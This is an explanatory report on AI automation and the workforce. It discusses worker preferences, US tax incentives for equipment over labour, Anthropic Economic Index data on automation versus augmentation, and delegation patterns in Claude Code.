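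Experience with AI may have a similar effect. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents at work and in daily life. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, as did people who trusted the agent or expected to save money. The preference may have come first, though, since people who like the idea of AI are more likely to try it. Many respondents were happy for an agent to do most of a task but wanted to supervise it or make the final decision.

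In the Stanford audit, workers who worried more about losing their jobs tended to want less automation. Some of that fear may be exaggerated. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But the spread of generative AI had not measurably changed job postings or layoffs in the most exposed occupations. Workers might welcome more automation if the fear faded, and less if layoffs did come.

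Workers who dislike their employer's choice of AI can also resist it. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 29 percent of employees admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, helped conduct the survey. Its definition of sabotage included using unapproved AI tools, so some of these employees evidently wanted to use different AI rather than less AI.

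### Why employers may automate more than workers want

An employer that automates a job saves the wage but doesn't bear the worker's loss. If someone earning $75,000 a year can only find another job at $50,000, they lose $25,000 a year. An employer that replaces them with a $65,000-a-year AI system saves $10,000, so it will buy the system even though the worker loses more than it gains. Customers may also gain if the employer lowers its prices, but the employer's decision doesn't ensure that the total gain exceeds the worker's loss.

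Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who co-wrote the audit, described a related danger in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He argues that when AI imitates people, it becomes a substitute for their labor, and they lose bargaining power to whoever controls the technology. When AI extends what people can do, employers still need them, so workers can demand a share of the gains. An employer may therefore profit more from AI that replaces people, even if both kinds of AI would produce equally valuable output, because it can keep more of the value.

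Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how this can influence which technologies companies develop. In their models, automation displaces workers from existing tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for labor elsewhere. Other innovations create new tasks that people do better than machines. Kulveit and colleagues summarize Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning that innovation skewed toward replacing workers can hold back both wages and productivity. Companies choose what to develop partly by what is profitable, so the mix of technologies isn't fixed in advance.

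The harm is greatest when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, because the worker loses a job and society saves very little. Industrial robots offer some evidence that displacement can outweigh the benefits of automation to workers. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand US workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. AI agents may have quite different effects, because they can assist office workers as well as replace them.

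### Lower taxes on equipment than on labor

The US tax system gives employers a further reason to automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the system has led to more automation than is good for society. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible taxes on capital and labor would raise employment by 4.02 percent. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports that they estimate average tax rates of 25 percent on labor over several decades and about 5 percent on equipment, software and buildings in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' summary of the research, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, puts the rate on labor higher, at more than 28.5 percent.

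Suppose a worker will take a job only if they keep at least $60,000 after tax. With a 25 percent tax, the employer must pay $80,000. If an AI system can do the job for $70,000, the employer saves $10,000 by switching, even though the worker would have been cheaper without the tax.

Whether society gains or loses when AI replaces a worker depends on what the worker does next. If the AI costs $70,000 and the worker moves to another job that produces $80,000 of value, society gains $10,000. If the worker instead stops working and values the free time at $60,000, society loses $10,000. Economists who disagree about taxing automation often disagree about which of these outcomes is more common.

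Congress lowered taxes on equipment and software again in 2025 by letting companies deduct the full cost at once instead of over several years. The table shows estimates for corporations from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Each estimate is the share of an investment's return that goes to tax over the investment's lifetime.

| Investment | Tax rate before the 2025 law | Tax rate after it |
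|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Custom software | 13.3 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Research and development | -28.5 percent | -47.2 percent |

A negative rate means the government subsidizes the investment. These estimates use a different method from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's, so the 3.3 percent isn't directly comparable with their 5 percent.

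The fall in the tax rate from 10.8 to 3.3 percent has a small effect on the cost of using equipment, because the tax applies only to the return on it. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that last five years, and its investors want 10 percent a year after tax. The chips must earn $20 a year to cover their replacement, plus the return and the tax on it. The lower rate reduces this total from about $31.20 to $30.30 a year, or by about 3 percent. The Congressional Research Service similarly estimates that the law reduced the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent on average and will raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

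By comparison, a 25 percent tax on pay raises the cost of the worker in the example by a third, from $60,000 to $80,000. Most of the incentive to automate therefore comes from heavy taxes on labor, and removing the new tax breaks would do little to reduce it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo likewise find that cutting labor taxes would raise employment much more than the uniform capital tax cuts between 2000 and 2018 did.

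The tax breaks also apply to copilots and autopilots alike. Both run on the same chips, and developers of both can deduct their research costs. A company that rents an AI agent could already deduct the fee in full, as it does wages, so the 2025 law helps it only if the vendor passes on its own savings. The tax on labor does favor autopilots, because a company that buys a copilot still has to employ the person who uses it.

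### Cheaper services and new kinds of work

Customers' wishes count too. A tax preparer may enjoy preparing returns, but clients may prefer to pay less. Wheeler and colleagues found that people do want more automation when they expect to save money, and a service usually has many more customers than workers. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, ignoring some of their workers' wishes could make most people better off.

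Another objection, from Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, is that critics of automation leave out what people can do once machines have taken over their old tasks. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other work for the store. As in the tax example, this argument is strong if the new work is about as valuable as the old, and weak if there is no new work.

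Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others showing that most US employment is now in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The same research finds that much of the new work came from innovations that augmented labor. These findings give reason to expect new jobs, but also to care which kind of AI investors fund. The change also took about eight decades, so it offers little comfort to someone who loses a job in their fifties.

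### Applying the mismatch test

A good deal of startup funding goes to tasks that workers don't want automated, but the share is close to what an even spread across tasks would produce. Investors trying to build what workers wanted would probably have put less money into these tasks, even allowing for the noisy ratings. If investors had favored unwelcome automation, these tasks would probably have made up more than 41 percent of the matches between companies and tasks, unless the method missed those investors' companies.

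Even a large mismatch could reflect what buyers want, since the tax on labor is enough to give employers a reason to want more automation than their staff do. This is also a partial answer to AEI's objection that nobody has clearly identified the market failure. The tax makes labor cost employers more than it costs society, so buyers can want too much automation even if venture capital doesn't influence them.

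A better test would classify each product as a copilot or an autopilot, weight it by the money it had raised, and use surveys of both employers and workers about which tasks they wanted AI to do. If investors favored autopilots for tasks that neither group wanted automated, it would be much harder to explain their investments as a response to demand.

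## What customers hand over to AI, from Anthropic's usage records

The Stanford audit asked workers what they would like AI to do, while usage records show what people have it do, though they can only choose among the products on sale. The most detailed public records come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic sells Claude and has filed to go public, so it has a stake in the results. It isn't obvious which way this would bias them, because heavy delegation would please investors who expect AI to do paid work, while collaboration is easier to defend to politicians and the public.

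### How Anthropic classifies conversations

For most editions of its Economic Index, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations and had Claude sort them so that researchers didn't need to read them. Claude assigns each conversation one of five interaction types, or none if nothing fits. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) groups two of the types as automation and three as augmentation.

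| Interaction type | What happens | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user sends corrections as needed | Editing an email, then making it more casual | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude develop the work together | Planning a lesson over several drafts | Augmentation |
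| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Explaining how a mortgage works | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Checking the argument of an essay | Augmentation |

Automation in this sense doesn't have to replace anyone's labor. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter might never have hired a translator, and in November 2025 only 46 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, were for work. Automation also differs from autonomy. Translating a paragraph into French counts as highly automated but leaves Claude very little to decide (Anthropic 2026, January edition).

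### The rise and partial reversal of delegation

On Claude.ai, directive use rose quickly during 2025 and then fell back.

| Date of conversations | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27 percent | 41 percent | 56 percent |
| August 2025 | 39 percent | 49 percent | 47 percent |
| November 2025 | 32 percent | 45 percent | 52 percent |

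In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose across many occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain the rise. They suggested that models had improved or that users had become more confident about delegating.

Three months later, more than half of the rise in directive use had disappeared. Augmentation's share then rose slightly, to 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The June 2026 edition focuses on what Claude produces and how much autonomy people give it.

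Part of the reversal could come from changes in the model used to sort conversations. When Appel and colleagues had an older version of Claude sort the August conversations, it classified 45 percent as automated instead of 49 percent. Anthropic changed the sorting model again for November, when the automated share also fell by four points. The model change less easily explains the seven-point fall in directive use.

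Anthropic says new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. Programmers were also moving their work out of Claude.ai. If the people who delegate most leave for another product, the remaining users will look more collaborative even if nobody has changed their habits. The programmers' move can't fully explain the November increase, because augmentation rose in many kinds of work.

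Experience does not seem to make people on Claude.ai delegate more. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to use Claude directively and more likely to refine work with it. Their conversations succeeded more often, by Claude's own assessment. Anthropic had previously suggested that sophisticated users might automate more, and it treats this result as evidence against that. But experience may not explain the difference, because people who found Claude disappointing will have left, and early users may always have worked differently.

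### Requests from companies' own software

Companies can also connect their software to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Of the API exchanges that Anthropic sampled, 77 percent were automated in August 2025 and about three quarters in November.

These figures are shares of exchanges, not of companies, so one company that sends a million requests counts for more than a thousand companies that send a hundred each. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) made a different claim, that three quarters of companies working with Claude used it to delegate whole tasks.

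The API figures also make it hard to tell whether a person is involved, because Anthropic sees each request and reply without any link to earlier ones. If a support system asks Claude to draft an answer, the exchange would probably count as directive even if an employee has to approve the draft. API users also gave Claude less autonomy on average than Claude.ai users did, and their tasks would have taken a person about 1.7 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for tasks on Claude.ai. Many companies seem to be automating small, well-defined steps.

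The automated share of API exchanges fell sharply in February 2026, but companies may not have taken work back from Claude. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to account for much of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests. If Claude writes some code, receives an error message and tries again, a single exchange from that process could look like collaboration even though no person took part. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies workflows.

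### Why another paper finds 78.7 percent augmentation

*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) uses data from the same index and classes 78.7 percent of interactions as augmentation. Its result differs from Anthropic's mainly because it counts feedback loops as augmentation, while Anthropic counts them as automation. Feedback loops make up 32.5 percent of the paper's total, so counting them as automation leaves 46.2 percent augmentation and 53.8 percent automation.

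Either classification is defensible, because a person who asks for a more casual email is still involved, but Claude does all the writing. The dispute matters because the same records support opposite views of AI and jobs depending on which classification is used.

The two analyses probably also weight the data differently. Feedback loops made up 10 to 14 percent of Claude.ai conversations at the three dates in the table, less than half of Jadhav and Danve's figure. Jadhav and Danve worked from patterns for 3,364 tasks and appear to have given each task equal weight. Correcting software errors accounted for 6 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, or about 60,000 in a sample of a million. In an equally weighted average, it would count the same as a task that appeared a hundred times.

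Jadhav and Danve also say Anthropic's research found augmentation ahead of automation by roughly four to one. The earliest figures in the table give a ratio of about 1.4 to one. Anthropic's figures are the better guide to what customers delegate because they count conversations.

### Evidence that customers pay to delegate

The best evidence of paid demand comes from programming. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was $14 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter of the growth. Programming as a whole contributed more, because companies such as Cursor also pay to use Claude in their own coding products. Cognition's revenue from its coding agent has also grown quickly.

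Sequoia's claim that agents now start more tasks in Cursor than people do is more doubtful. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, reported in February 2026 that its agent had twice as many users as autocomplete, whereas in March 2025 autocomplete had about 2.5 times as many users as the agent. These user figures confirm a large shift toward delegation, but they don't show that agents start the tasks, since users normally tell the agent what to do.

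Claude Code's records show a similar division of labor. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. These customers were paying for Claude to carry out projects while they kept most of the planning. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so it understates how much customers delegate.

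Users who knew more about their task also delegated more per instruction. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. This suggests that people don't delegate only because the product encourages it, since experts would be the most likely to notice and take back control. The mix of work users gave Claude Code also changed. Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20 percent.

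Price doesn't seem to have held companies back much. Appel and colleagues found that the most common API tasks tended to cost more than less common ones, and concluded that capability and the value of the work mattered more than cost. Companies that pay for each request have a reason to stop if the results are useless, though some are startups spending investors' money.

### How products change what people delegate

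The same person may delegate more in one product than in another. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much autonomy people gave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. People used the products to make different things, which explains about a third of the gap. The rest arose because people gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code on the same kind of task.

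People made similar requests for blog posts in Claude Code as in chat and Cowork. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only a single prompt in Claude Code.

Claude Code users chose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

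This is the closest available comparison of one model in two interfaces, but it doesn't settle whether demand or supply leads. People choose which product to open, so the difference could reflect what they already wanted. Someone who wants to discuss every paragraph will probably use chat, and someone who wants a finished post may go straight to Claude Code.

Developers have other ways to influence delegation. They can train a model to finish tasks without asking questions, so a user gives one instruction where they might otherwise have had a conversation. They can also sell flat-rate subscriptions, which let customers delegate more tasks at no extra charge until they reach the usage limit, while API customers pay for each task.

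Defaults probably matter too, but people can and do override them. Sonnet was the default on paid Claude.ai accounts in February 2026, yet 51 percent of use on those accounts involved Opus, a more powerful model. These users evidently cared enough about quality to change a setting, though they might care less about how often an agent asks for permission.

### Experiments that could separate demand from supply

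A developer could separate the two by assigning defaults at random. Suppose half of a product's users start with an agent that finishes tasks alone and half with one that checks in before each major step, and everyone can switch with one click. After a month, 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second are using the autonomous version.

If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 20 percent of users would switch to autonomy, 40 percent would switch to supervision, and the remaining 40 percent would keep whichever default they were given. A company that made autonomy the default would therefore record 60 percent autonomous use, though only a third of those users would have switched to it from a supervised default.

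A randomized price change would test how much delegation depends on discounts. If a vendor doubled the price of unattended work for randomly chosen customers and they barely cut back, they would probably have strong reasons to delegate apart from price. Appel and colleagues' comparison of cheap and expensive tasks is weaker evidence, because expensive tasks may also be more valuable. None of the index editions includes a price experiment.

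Claude Code offers some evidence about what people choose. By default, it asks for permission before many actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used the product about 750 times did it in over 40 percent. The default favors supervision, so it cannot have caused this increase.

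The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead. Some may have preferred a setting that reduced permission requests without eliminating them. As on Claude.ai, people who disliked the product had time to leave before becoming experienced users.

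### What employers do with the time saved

Delegation by users doesn't show whether their employers want fewer staff. In a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2023–24, about 27 percent of businesses using AI said it had taken over tasks that workers used to do, but only about 5 percent reported any change in headcount because of AI. That survey predates most of the agents now on sale. In a regional survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in August 2025, 1 percent of service firms reported AI-related layoffs in the previous six months.

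Companies that use Claude seem to be hiring less without laying off many people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies. Two thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service or legal services. Only two had eliminated jobs and laid off the people who held them. The cuts to outsourcing fit Sequoia's prediction that AI would replace outside suppliers first.

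Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All of them were Anthropic customers, so companies that had tried AI and given up would not appear.

The interviews also show that users and buyers can want different things from the same use of AI. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent reduced its costs, while 7 percent directly benefited employees. One executive found that staff didn't want to reveal how much time AI was saving them, because they hoped to spend those 10 hours a week walking their dogs.

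Surveys about agents can overstate companies' commitment to autonomy. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 percent of organizations use agents for multi-stage work, and 16 percent use them for processes that span teams. An agent can carry out several stages and still wait for approval between them. Battery Ventures' figure of 5 percent for fully autonomous systems better measures demand for removing people.

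In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42 percent of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI projects before full use, up from 17 percent a year earlier. These companies may still have spent as much on AI, since they could move money from abandoned experiments to a product that works. In Battery's survey, nearly all the executives were increasing their AI budgets.

### Timing and pullback

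In programming, companies were paying to delegate work to AI a year or less after investors took up the idea, which is well within the normal time for a new product. Andreessen Horowitz published its argument about selling labor in August 2024. By August 2025, companies were paying for API traffic that consisted mostly of automated exchanges, with coding the largest use. Anthropic's records begin in December 2024, so they don't cover how much people delegated before investors became interested.

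AI use lags further behind investors' hopes in fields other than computing. Office and administrative tasks made up 13 percent of API exchanges in November 2025, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 46 percent. The shares for automated sales outreach and market trading at least doubled over the next three months, but from a low base. Investors who value AI companies based on the wages of accountants and consultants are still relying mostly on a forecast that AI will do that work.

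The pullback test is harder to apply. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude.ai users had shifted back toward collaboration, and in the same month it released Cowork, which can do office work with less supervision. Claude Code was growing rapidly at the time, and people had begun using it for writing and analysis as well as programming, so Anthropic had good reason to think office workers would pay for something similar. Without that context, the release looks like a company promoting autonomy after its users had moved away from it.

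Customers would be pulling back if they stopped paying for autonomous products or chose more supervised ones, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing very fast. The abandoned projects in the S&P survey come closer to a pullback, and investors kept funding agents afterward. Still, companies were dropping particular projects while the market as a whole grew, so investors could continue without ignoring demand.
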